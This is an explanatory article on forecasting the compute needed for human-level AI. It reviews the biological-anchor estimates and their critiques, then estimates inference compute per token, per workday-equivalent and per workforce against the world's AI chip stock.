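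Liu (2024) worked through the method independently in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* and found that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world output. At Epoch AI's 2023 price of 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar, that much money would buy about 10^34 FLOP, which is within Barnett's range, even though the two conclusions sound opposite. They differ mainly in whether they allow for falling prices and better methods.

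### Objections and replies

The most basic objection to the biological anchors is that brains and networks may use computation so differently that one is no guide to the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expected a change of method that would make the calculation irrelevant. Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* had more specific doubts. A person cannot live ten times longer to collect more data, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with unlimited data. In that case a smaller network could match them, and the anchors would overestimate the compute needed. But people choose what to learn from and need far less text than a language model, so the brain may get more out of each operation, and a network may need more compute than the anchors suggest.

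Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied to such doubts in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He valued the method for the limits it sets. If as much compute as evolution used would surely be enough, a forecaster who expects that amount to become affordable can rule out very late dates. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that even this limit is incomplete, because Cotra's figure leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world the animals lived in.

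In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett noted that Cotra's combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and doubted that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. His own method is hardly better, since the slowdown factor alone moves the answer by nearly ten orders of magnitude. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* records the economist David Roodman's objections to how Cotra combined the rival anchors.

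The blogger Scott Alexander defended the averaging in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He wrote that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth by averaging several possibilities, including an alien landing and the Second Coming. The economist's forecast might be sensible, but nobody should trust the process that produced it.

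This complaint is fair for the evolution anchor, since the number of worms in the sea has no clear bearing on how hard it is to train a network. It is weaker against the middle anchors, which are based on measured properties of real networks.

The anchors also leave out data and methods. *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, a prize-winning critique from 2022, argues that they do not show which network designs would keep improving with scale, or how to search for such designs. Carlsmith's partial answer was that training is a way to turn computation and data into software nobody knows how to write, but this helps only if enough data exist. Cotra's median model needed 22 trillion data points, and one reader of her update compared this with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text.

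The direct approach has its own data problem. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) identifies the continuation of current scaling laws as one of the approach's two key assumptions, and those laws describe internet text. A model that perfectly imitated the internet would imitate its average author. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* added that the floor in a scaling law is specific to one network design and one dataset, and may be unrelated to human ability. Barnett and Besiroglu can at least answer that their inputs are measurable. They proposed timing volunteers who reveal a text word by word until they are 90% sure who wrote it, and checking the method on chess and Go, where we know how much compute mastery took.

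### The estimates beside today's models

Grok 4's 2025 training run used 5×10^26 FLOP, about six times Epoch AI's 2022 projection for that year and well above the top of the projection's interval. But many leading models used much less. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* cites Epoch AI's estimates of about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5×10^25 for GPT-5, and Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26.

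Models trained on budgets of this order can now do long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Of 19 test tasks that take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once. The tasks can be much longer when the goal is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations that would take people months to years, including a C compiler. AI systems have also proved long-open conjectures, including the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. For that proof, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model whose training compute is unknown.

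Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to account for better methods since then. Alexander cites a measured gain in algorithmic efficiency of threefold a year. At that rate, Grok 4's training run is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, and a 2026 Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to slightly less. Even at sixfold a year, both would stay below 10^31 FLOP.

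For software engineering, every anchor from the short horizon upwards was too high, most of them by a factor of thousands or more. The error is clearest for the medium-horizon anchor. A 12-hour task falls in the middle of its band, yet models that can do such tasks were trained with perhaps a hundred-thousandth of its 3×10^34 FLOP. The horizon in Cotra's formula is the wait for feedback in training, which can differ from the length of the finished task. The assumption that long tasks require long waits was wrong here, and Cotra had already begun to doubt it in 2022.

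The unadjusted lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP was too low, because GPT-4 used about 20 times as much and could not do most jobs. Cotra's adjusted estimate of 10^28 FLOP looks about right for software work. It was probably too low for transformative AI, since models have passed it in 2020-equivalent compute without yet causing anything like an Industrial Revolution, although slow adoption could also explain that.

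The larger anchors remain untested for most human work, and some may stay so for a long time. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, delays in passing data between chips would cap a training run on current set-ups at 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. That is at or below the short-horizon anchor and far below the four above it, so reaching those four would require better methods or different hardware.

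The direct approach is harder to disprove because it estimates an upper bound. Today's models do multi-day software tasks with less training compute than its central range, which is consistent with such a bound. Only a model that exceeded the bound and still failed at the task would count against it.

Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does has held up. GPT-5 would perform roughly 10^12 to 5×10^12 FLOP/s at the pace of human thought, about eight tokens a second, which is 200 to 1,000 times less. But GPT-5 does only part of what a brain does, since it does not control a body or learn lastingly from a day's work.

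Alexander's retrospective attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to the supply side. She and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, had expected effective compute (physical compute multiplied by gains in method) to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, mostly because methods improved much faster than they had assumed. In 2025 John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, and its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the anchors were reasonable, but the evidence is thin because 2030 matches current opinion rather than anything that has happened yet.

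*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* attributes more of the speed-up to models that use extra compute while answering. GPT-5 used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times its predecessor's. Alexander considers this shift too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. He is right about the date of the highest anchors, but a forecaster estimating what one particular job needs cannot ignore a factor of ten or more.

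### Why "human-level" stays in dispute

These estimates have different targets. Carlsmith's is the brain's performance on tasks, Cotra's in 2020 was an economic upheaval, and the direct approach's is papers that could pass for a scientist's. A model can therefore be above human level by one measure and below it by another, for example if it writes a compiler in days but falls short of the standard for an employee at Epoch AI.

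Task length alone is not enough to estimate training compute either. Cotra observed in 2026 that few tasks take a year in the sense that fixing a bug takes an hour, because most large projects split into pieces of a few weeks. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might keep a project of any size moving, and there would be little reason to use the long-horizon anchor. She doubted that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Her stricter test for the full automation of AI research was whether a company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow down by only a quarter. She gave that a 10% chance by the end of 2026.

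Some forecasters have stopped using biology to set the target. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, now derives the compute needed for an automated programmer from measured time horizons on coding tasks. Its milestone is an AI that the leading company would choose over its human software engineers if it could keep only one of them for coding. That goal is much narrower than automating most human work, but observers could agree on whether a company had reached it.

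## Estimating the compute used for one piece of work

Once a model can do a task, forecasters can estimate the compute it needs by counting the tokens it uses and multiplying by the operations per token, without having to reason from brains or scaling laws. Both numbers vary, because a token takes more computation at the end of a long document than at the start of a short one, and the same task may take thousands or millions of tokens, depending on how the model approaches it.

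### What one token takes

Estimates usually start from the 2N rule, under which a model uses 2 FLOP per token for each of its N active parameters. Epoch AI based its May 2026 estimates on Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. By this rule, each token takes 64 billion FLOP.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with every earlier token in its context, the text it is working from. Each layer of the network has several "heads" that do this side by side. For every earlier token, a head works through two lists of numbers: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds what the token contributes. Each number takes one multiplication and one addition, so

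attention FLOP per token = 2 × (key length + value length) × heads × layers × tokens of context

Kimi K2.6 has 64 heads in each of its 61 layers, with keys and values of about 128 numbers each. Every token of context adds 2 × 256 × 64 × 61, or about 2 million FLOP. With 8,000 tokens of context, attention adds 16 billion FLOP, a quarter of what the parameters take. At 32,000 tokens the two are equal, and at 128,000 attention takes four times as much as the parameters. For an agent with a context that long, the 2N rule alone would underestimate the arithmetic by a factor of about five.

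### Reading the input and writing the output

A model handles a request in two stages, which strain different parts of the chip. In the reading stage, or prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and saves their keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens at once. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the speed of reading depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

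Writing, or decoding, depends mainly on memory speed, because for every token the chip must fetch not only the parameters but also the whole KV cache. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, express the limit this way:

time per token ≥ the larger of
- (bytes of parameters + bytes of cache) ÷ memory speed
- 2 × N × number of users ÷ arithmetic speed

A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 70 gigabytes on a single H100. The chip has to read all of it to generate each token, which takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second for one user. At that rate it performs about 7×10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak.

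Batching, or writing for many users with one fetch of the parameters, raises this share, but each user needs a separate cache. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model of the size in this example, the cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of context needs some 20 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and once the parameters are loaded, only half of that agent's cache fits, which is why providers spread a model over many chips. Model designers also try to shrink the cache. Kimi stores its keys and values in compressed form, at about 35 kilobytes per token. Working on them in that form roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic while the model writes, but the chip has spare arithmetic capacity at that stage.

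Ali and colleagues argue that agents lose most of the benefit of batching, because each step has to wait for the one before. This is true of a single agent, but a provider can batch the steps of different people's agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested chips by replaying recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in one test a single server handled 384 sessions at once.

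The recordings came from 393 sessions at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. They include the length and timing of each request but not its content, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*. In the tests with one large Chinese model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. An agent sends its whole history again at every step, so most of the input is text the model has already processed. If the provider has kept the KV cache from the previous step, the model needs to process only the new text.

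Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history. In total it sends about 10 million tokens of input, of which only 200,000 are new. Without a cache, the model would process about fifty times as much text. Quilici and colleagues report that the cache could supply more than 95% of the input in their sessions, but software does not always achieve this. In a test of the model MiniMax M3, one set-up divided the cache among groups of chips, and requests often went to a group that did not hold their history. The cache supplied 28.8% of the input, when 96% was possible, so the chips processed about 18 times as much text as necessary.

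### A rack of 72 chips serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI combined these limits in a model of one Nvidia GB200 rack. The rack's 72 chips can together perform 7.2×10^17 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and move 576 terabytes per second to and from memory. In the model, each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back at a rate of at least 35 tokens per second.

Reading 8,000 tokens takes about 5×10^14 FLOP for the parameters, or 0.7 milliseconds of the rack's time. Attention runs at half the speed because it uses 8-bit numbers, and including it brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Memory hardly matters at this stage.

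To write 1,000 tokens for each user, the rack must fetch Kimi's parameters from memory 1,000 times, once per token. A single token uses only 32 billion of the trillion parameters, but the tokens of many users together use nearly all of them. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and fetching them 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. Fetching the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. The arithmetic also takes up to 0.5 milliseconds per user, but the chips can do it while they wait for data from memory.

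If the rack alternated between the two stages, its arithmetic units would stand idle during writing and its memory links during reading. Providers avoid this by splitting the reading into chunks and running them while the rack writes for other users, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a batch is then whichever is longer, all the arithmetic or all the memory traffic. For B users, in milliseconds, that is

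time per batch ≈ the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

Up to about 870 users, memory limits the speed, and each extra user adds little time. A batch of 100 users gets about 109,000 tokens a second in total, and a batch of 870 gets about 667,000. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the speed, so adding users slows everyone down without raising the total.

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, so the large model needs fewer fetches from memory. In Epoch AI's calculation, this triples the speed of generating tokens when memory is the limit. The rack can then get close to the maximum output set by its arithmetic speed with fewer users, though that maximum stays the same. Epoch AI gives the final theoretical output as 610,000 tokens a second in one place and 640,000 in another.

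Real racks fall short of this. The uncorrected model was too optimistic by a factor of five on average, though by less at high output, when compared with the 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. Epoch AI fitted a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token, in addition to the efficiencies of 65% for arithmetic and 30% for memory. With these corrections, the estimate for the rack drops to 400,000 tokens a second. This is an extrapolation, because the fastest of the Kimi tests used systems much smaller than a full rack.

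The answer also depends heavily on input length. When Epoch AI applied the model to all such racks, including a newer version, output at 25,000 tokens of input was less than a third of the output at 8,000, and at 128,000 it was a fortieth. These figures are too low for a well-run agent service, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange with nothing saved from the step before.

### Why one task takes more tokens than before

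Researchers call the computation a model does while answering test-time compute, to distinguish it from the compute used in training. Nearly all the tokens that early chatbots wrote were part of the answer. Reasoning models first write out a chain of intermediate steps, which the user often never sees. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, it writes about 34 times as many tokens as a model that gives the same answer directly. Epoch AI found that responses to benchmark questions have been getting longer over time, and Ali and colleagues describe agents that write thousands of hidden tokens before taking a single action.

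Agents multiply this compute by the number of steps they take. A coding agent might repeatedly read a file, change it, run a test and read the error message. It may also start sub-agents, which begin with an empty context and must read their instructions. Some systems make several attempts in parallel and keep the best, or have a second model check the first one's work.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, while models grew 4,000-fold. Over the same period, the software tasks that models could do went from a few seconds of human work to a few hours, an increase of several thousandfold, so tokens per hour of human work rose by a factor of a few tens. Ord thinks the cost of the best performance may well have grown exponentially too, despite large gains in efficiency.

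METR's public data on individual runs give little sign that AI work is becoming more expensive relative to human work. Across successive leading models, successful runs on tasks near the limit of each model's ability cost about 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. However, successful runs tend to be cheaper than failed ones, and including failures noticeably raises the figures for some reasoning models.

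### Adding the cost of failed attempts

A customer wants an acceptable result, and someone has to pay for the attempts that do not produce one. If every attempt has the same chance of success,

compute per accepted result = (compute per attempt + compute for checking) ÷ share of attempts accepted

If an attempt takes one H100-hour, checking it takes 0.2, and 60% of attempts pass, each accepted result takes two H100-hours on average (1.2 divided by 0.6). Ali and colleagues give a version of this calculation in money, which also includes the cost of the agent's tools.

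The formula can mislead when failures cluster on particular tasks. The best agent in the Center for AI Safety's test did acceptable work on 15.8% of freelance projects, so the formula gives 6.3 attempts per accepted project. But an agent that cannot edit video will fail at a video project every time, and a person will still have to do the work.

The compute used also depends on whether attempts run in parallel or one after another. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. Four parallel attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success and always use four attempts' worth of compute. Making up to four attempts one after another, and stopping at the first success, gives the same chance but uses an average of 1.9 attempts' worth. Parallel attempts save time but use about twice the compute.

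Even a low error rate can greatly increase the compute needed for a long task. If each of K steps fails with probability p, and any failure means starting again, Ali and colleagues calculate that an agent does 1/(1 − p)^K times the minimum work. For a 50-step task, that is 65% more work at a 1% failure rate and 2.7 times as much at 2%. These figures apply if the agent finishes every failed attempt before noticing the failure. If it stops at the failed step, the extra work for 50 steps at 1% is only 31%. If it keeps good enough records to resume from the last successful step, the extra is about 1%.

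### Measured use

METR's software tasks provide the most useful token counts, and the range of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday-equivalent comes from them. Epoch AI multiplied GPT-5's token use on hour-long tasks by eight, which assumes that an eight-hour task takes eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. METR's tasks could barely test this assumption at the time, because only 14 of the 170 took a person eight hours or more. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 are that long.

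The counts may also be higher than necessary. A July note on measuring ability by METR (2026) explains that evaluators commonly raise the token limit until more tokens no longer improve the score. METR proposes instead measuring the smallest expenditure that reaches a given score, which would matter more to a buyer. This measure is defined only for scores the model can reach.

SemiAnalysis has published figures for office work, such as turning spreadsheets into dashboards and analysing company earnings. The firm paid an average of about $0.99 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, against list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output. The average was low because its agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, and more than 90% of the input came from the cache at $0.50 per million. One reader estimated from the firm's examples that using agents for eight hours' worth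 of analyst work cost $7 to $30, or about 7 to 30 million tokens at the average price. The examples are few and the firm chose them, so they probably favour work that suits agents.

This seems to be several times METR's figure, but the two counts may measure different things. If the cache supplies 90% of the 7 to 30 million tokens, the model processes only 0.7 to 3 million, which is close to the lower part of the range from METR's tasks. Anyone counting an agent's tokens should report separately how many the model wrote, how many it read for the first time and how many came from the cache.

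The assumed ratio of tokens read to tokens written can greatly change an estimate. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 24 million per employee per day. Epoch AI assumed 25 tokens read for each one written, which gives about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. Using the ratio from the median request in the AgentX recordings would give only about 110,000.

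### One workday-equivalent in H100-hours

The calculation from the first section can now use the METR range. GPT-5 performs an estimated 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At an assumed 10% utilisation, an H100 performs 2×10^14 useful operations per second, or 7.2×10^17 per hour. The middle row uses the geometric mean of each range.

| Case | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | H100-hours | Share of a brain's day |
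|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 million | 100 billion | 8×10^16 | 0.1 | 1/360 |
| Middle | 2.5 million | 245 billion | 6×10^17 | 0.9 | 1/47 |
| High | 8 million | 600 billion | 4.8×10^18 | 6.7 | 1/6 |

At 30% utilisation the H100-hours fall to a third, and at 5% they double, so the full range is from about 0.04 to 13.

The last column uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, or 2.9×10^19 FLOP over eight hours. Even the high case takes only a sixth of that. A forecaster who used the brain figure at the same utilisation would estimate 40 H100-hours per worker for those eight hours, at least six times too many for the tasks GPT-5 can do. But METR's tasks leave out most of what an employee does in a day, so the comparison does not show that the model is more efficient than a brain.

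The assumed 10% utilisation has to account for everything the simple product leaves out, so it needs some justification. Epoch AI's rack has the 8-bit speed of about 180 H100s. At 400,000 tokens a second, it writes about 8 million tokens per H100-hour and reads eight times as many. Counting only the tokens it writes gives a utilisation of about 7%. A model with 50 to 300 billion active parameters would presumably need 1.6 to 9 times as much computation per token as Kimi. On that basis, a workday-equivalent takes about 0.2 to 9 H100-hours, close to the range in the table.

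In *Compute as People*, Milkweed uses API prices (what outside developers pay per token) and the cost of renting chips to estimate that an hour of expert work that models can already do takes half an H100-hour, or four H100-hours for a workday. This is towards the upper end of the range in the table. Li and Bye avoid estimating tokens per workday by counting how many continuously running agents a chip can support, but they still need to assume how much work an agent does in an hour.

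Failed attempts add to the compute needed. If half of all attempts succeed, the middle case rises from 0.9 H100-hours to about 1.7, not counting any checking. For routine computer work, 0.5 to 10 H100-hours per workday-equivalent seems a reasonable planning range, with the lower half more likely where caching works well.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI's staff use far more than this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices in mid-August, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The median in late March was $14 a day, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that researchers' median output tokens in June were 56 times the level of November 2025. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026)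 reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's heaviest user went through about 100 billion tokens a month. About six years earlier, the heaviest user had used about 100,000.

API prices include a profit margin, which OpenAI does not pay when it uses its own models. Epoch AI guesses that the margin is about half the price. The median researcher's $600 a day would then cover about $300 of computing, which buys 120 H100-hours at the rental price of $2.50 per hour assumed earlier for training. That is equivalent to five chips running around the clock. The $7,000 would be equivalent to nearly 60.

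That is about 140 times the middle case in the table, and researchers surely do not get 140 days of work from their agents every day. The true margin may be much larger than half, which would make the compute smaller. Researchers also have unusually cheap access to the newest models and can afford to let agents explore ideas that fail. Their spending is a poor guide to what a job needs, but it may be a fair guide to what some workers will use when tokens are plentiful.

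Counting the hours that agents run helps little with the conversion. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, but an agent-workday is just eight hours of an agent running, and the agent may do more or less in that time than a person would. OpenAI also found that by June, the top 1% of daily users across the company were running more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents. People also still have to steer the agents. According to an AI classifier that OpenAI used to judge its researchers' sessions, over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

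The figures have other limits. "Researcher" includes managers and people who build infrastructure, the counts leave out some tools, and OpenAI is describing the use of its own product. They are still among the most detailed usage figures any leading AI company has published.

### Experiments in AI research

For most office work, tokens account for nearly all the compute. An accountant's agent may run a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet takes a negligible number of operations. AI research is different because the work consists largely of training and testing other models, so

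compute per research result = compute for the agent's tokens + compute for its experiments

Experiments can easily use far more compute than the agent that designs them. Suppose an agent uses one H100-hour to design a test, and the test trains a small model on 100 H100s for ten hours. The total is 1,001 H100-hours, so an agent that needed half as many tokens would save only 0.05%. An agent that found an equally informative test a tenth of the size would save far more.

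The way OpenAI divides its chips shows that experiments are a large part of the total. Epoch AI estimated that in autumn 2025 the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them to run models. The remaining 620,000 or so were for training and experiments. Many of those would have been busy with large training runs, so 620,000 is an upper limit on the number used for experiments.

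Agents seem to increase the demand for experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its compute had also grown, so it is hard to know how much of the rise came from agents rather than from more chips. It calls compute a "gating factor" for progress that may become more important as other obstacles diminish.

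In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Work on other models increased and took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if a lack of compute was limiting their work.

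METR has proposed a measure for research that includes all these costs. The Decoder describes it as the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money, counting labour, the running of the AI and the compute for experiments. The AI is better value than the person below that budget, but not above it. An agent that used few tokens but chose its experiments badly would have a low expenditure horizon.

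## Scaling up to a workforce and comparing with the compute that exists

A workday-equivalent of routine computer work takes roughly 0.5 to 10 H100-hours, so the compute for a whole role depends largely on how many people it employs. A chip that runs around the clock supplies 24 H100-hours a day, which gives

H100-equivalents = workers × workday-equivalents each per day × H100-hours per workday-equivalent ÷ 24

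The second factor is 1 if AI does as much work as each person now does in a day. It is lower if AI takes over only part of the job, and higher if people find new uses for cheap AI labour. With a factor of 1, two of the roles would need these numbers of H100-equivalents:

| Role | At 0.5 H100-hours | At 0.9 (middle case for GPT-5) | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million software engineers | 0.6 million | 1.1 million | 12.5 million |
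| 1 billion office workers | 21 million | 38 million | 420 million |

The low figure for software engineers is about a third of the compute OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The high figure for office workers is more than eight times the combined compute of all the AI chips likely to exist at the end of 2026.

### The chips that exist and who uses them

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were in use. Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready for installation and does not subtract those that owners have retired. Retirements hardly affect the total while most of the stock is less than two years old, but delays between sale and first use do. Epoch AI calculated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six.

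The stock has grown a lot since then. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. If they kept growing at that rate, the stock reached about 39 million by the end of September 2026 and will be nearly 50 million by the end of December. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That fits the estimate, since it is a quarter of the roughly 8 million the estimate implies for all chip makers, and TPUs made up about a fifth of the stock at the end of 2025.

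Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They rent much of it out, so ownership says little about who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five leading laboratories:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running |
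|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The OpenAI figure is based on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H100 at about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and other equipment, and Nvidia's newer GB200 at about 2,090 watts for 2.5 times the speed. If OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, 1.9 gigawatts is enough for 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million, so the estimate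 looks fairly reliable. The Anthropic estimate is less reliable because it depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much power Anthropic had.

Together the five laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the chips then running (about half if only 12 million were running). The rest ran smaller developers' models, image and video generators, research in biology and robotics, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Outside analysts estimated that recommenders took about half of Meta's AI chips in 2025. A forecaster who compares a role's needs with the whole world stock assumes that all this other work would stop.

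The leading laboratories use only part of their compute to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If serving typically takes half of a laboratory's compute, the five laboratories were using about 3 million H100-equivalents to serve their models, or roughly one in seven of all the chips sold. A laboratory can move chips from research to serving when demand for a product surges, but this delays its next model.

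The leading laboratories' share of the world's compute has probably risen since. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

### How many digital workers OpenAI could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divided the tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day by the tokens in one person's working day. The count of OpenAI's chips left GPT-5's daily output uncertain by a factor of ten, and Epoch AI also estimated that output from ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus 25% for outside developers, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day at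 the time, so the figure is at least plausible.

The number of tokens in a working day is even less certain. Estimating it from human thinking speed gave 80 million workers, while using METR's token counts gave 2.4 to 24 million, so the wide interval seems reasonable.

Calculating in H100-hours gives a similar result. The 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI then used for serving supplied 11.5 million H100-hours a day. At the planning range of 0.5 to 10 H100-hours per workday-equivalent, that was enough for 1.2 to 23 million workday-equivalents. This is a weak check, because the planning range comes partly from METR's token counts. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for serving, if half its fleet did that work. Scaling up the median in proportion gives about 13 million workers.

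Dividing OpenAI's compute by the speed of a human brain gives a far lower number, about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. The brain-based count assumes that each worker's brain works 24 hours a day. With an eight-hour day, the same chips could match about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of 7 million. The rest of the gap exists because GPT-5 needs far fewer operations for the tasks it can do than a brain would perform in the same working time. The brain-based count was a reasonable guess before such systems existed, but it has little value for computer work now that researchers can measure token use directly.

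How large 7 million seems depends on the role. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI laboratories together employ about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. But the world's workforce is several hundred times larger than 7 million. Epoch AI concluded that this many digital workers could not by themselves cause explosive economic growth, but might speed up AI research if laboratories concentrated them there. The compute needed for experiments would limit their use in research, though. If each digital researcher needed even one H100 for experiments, 7 million of them would need four times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

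### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Measuring capacity in tokens avoids having to define a worker. In May 2026 Epoch AI scaled up its model of a single rack serving Kimi K2.6 to all the Blackwell chips (Nvidia's GB200 and GB300) sold by the end of 2025. The roughly 27,000 GB200 racks could each produce 400,000 output tokens a second on requests with 8,000 tokens of input, or about 11 billion a second in total. Another 21,000 GB300 racks, whose chips are faster, bring the total to about 20 billion. With 25,000 tokens of input, a typical length for a coding agent's requests, the total falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million. Divided among everyone on Earth, these totals come to between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per person per month.

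Epoch AI compared this capacity with several rough measures of demand. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. That figure probably includes input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, Google was generating about 130 million output tokens a second. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second.

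The third measure is based on software engineers, who are among the heaviest users of AI. There are about 30 million in the world, and 47% of the developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If the same share of all engineers each needed 1 million output tokens a day, like the average Meta employee, their total demand would be about 160 million tokens a second. If each instead spent $300 a day on Kimi K2.6, matching the AI budget some Apple engineers reportedly have, that would buy each of them 25 million output tokens and raise total demand to about 4 billion a second. Epoch AI rounds the range to 0.2 to 4 billion.

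Even the top of that range is within the 6 billion tokens a second available for medium-length requests, but it is eight times the capacity for long ones. Engineers working with very long inputs could therefore run short of compute while everyone else had plenty. However, a service with a good cache could handle far more long requests than this capacity figure implies. The top of the demand range may also be too high, because $300 is a spending limit and most engineers may spend much less.

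### One billion office workers

If a billion office workers each used 1 million output tokens a day, they would need 10^15 tokens a day, or 11.6 billion a second. That is about twice the 6 billion a second that Blackwell chips could supply for medium-length requests. At 25 million tokens a day each, they would need 289 billion a second, or 48 times that capacity.

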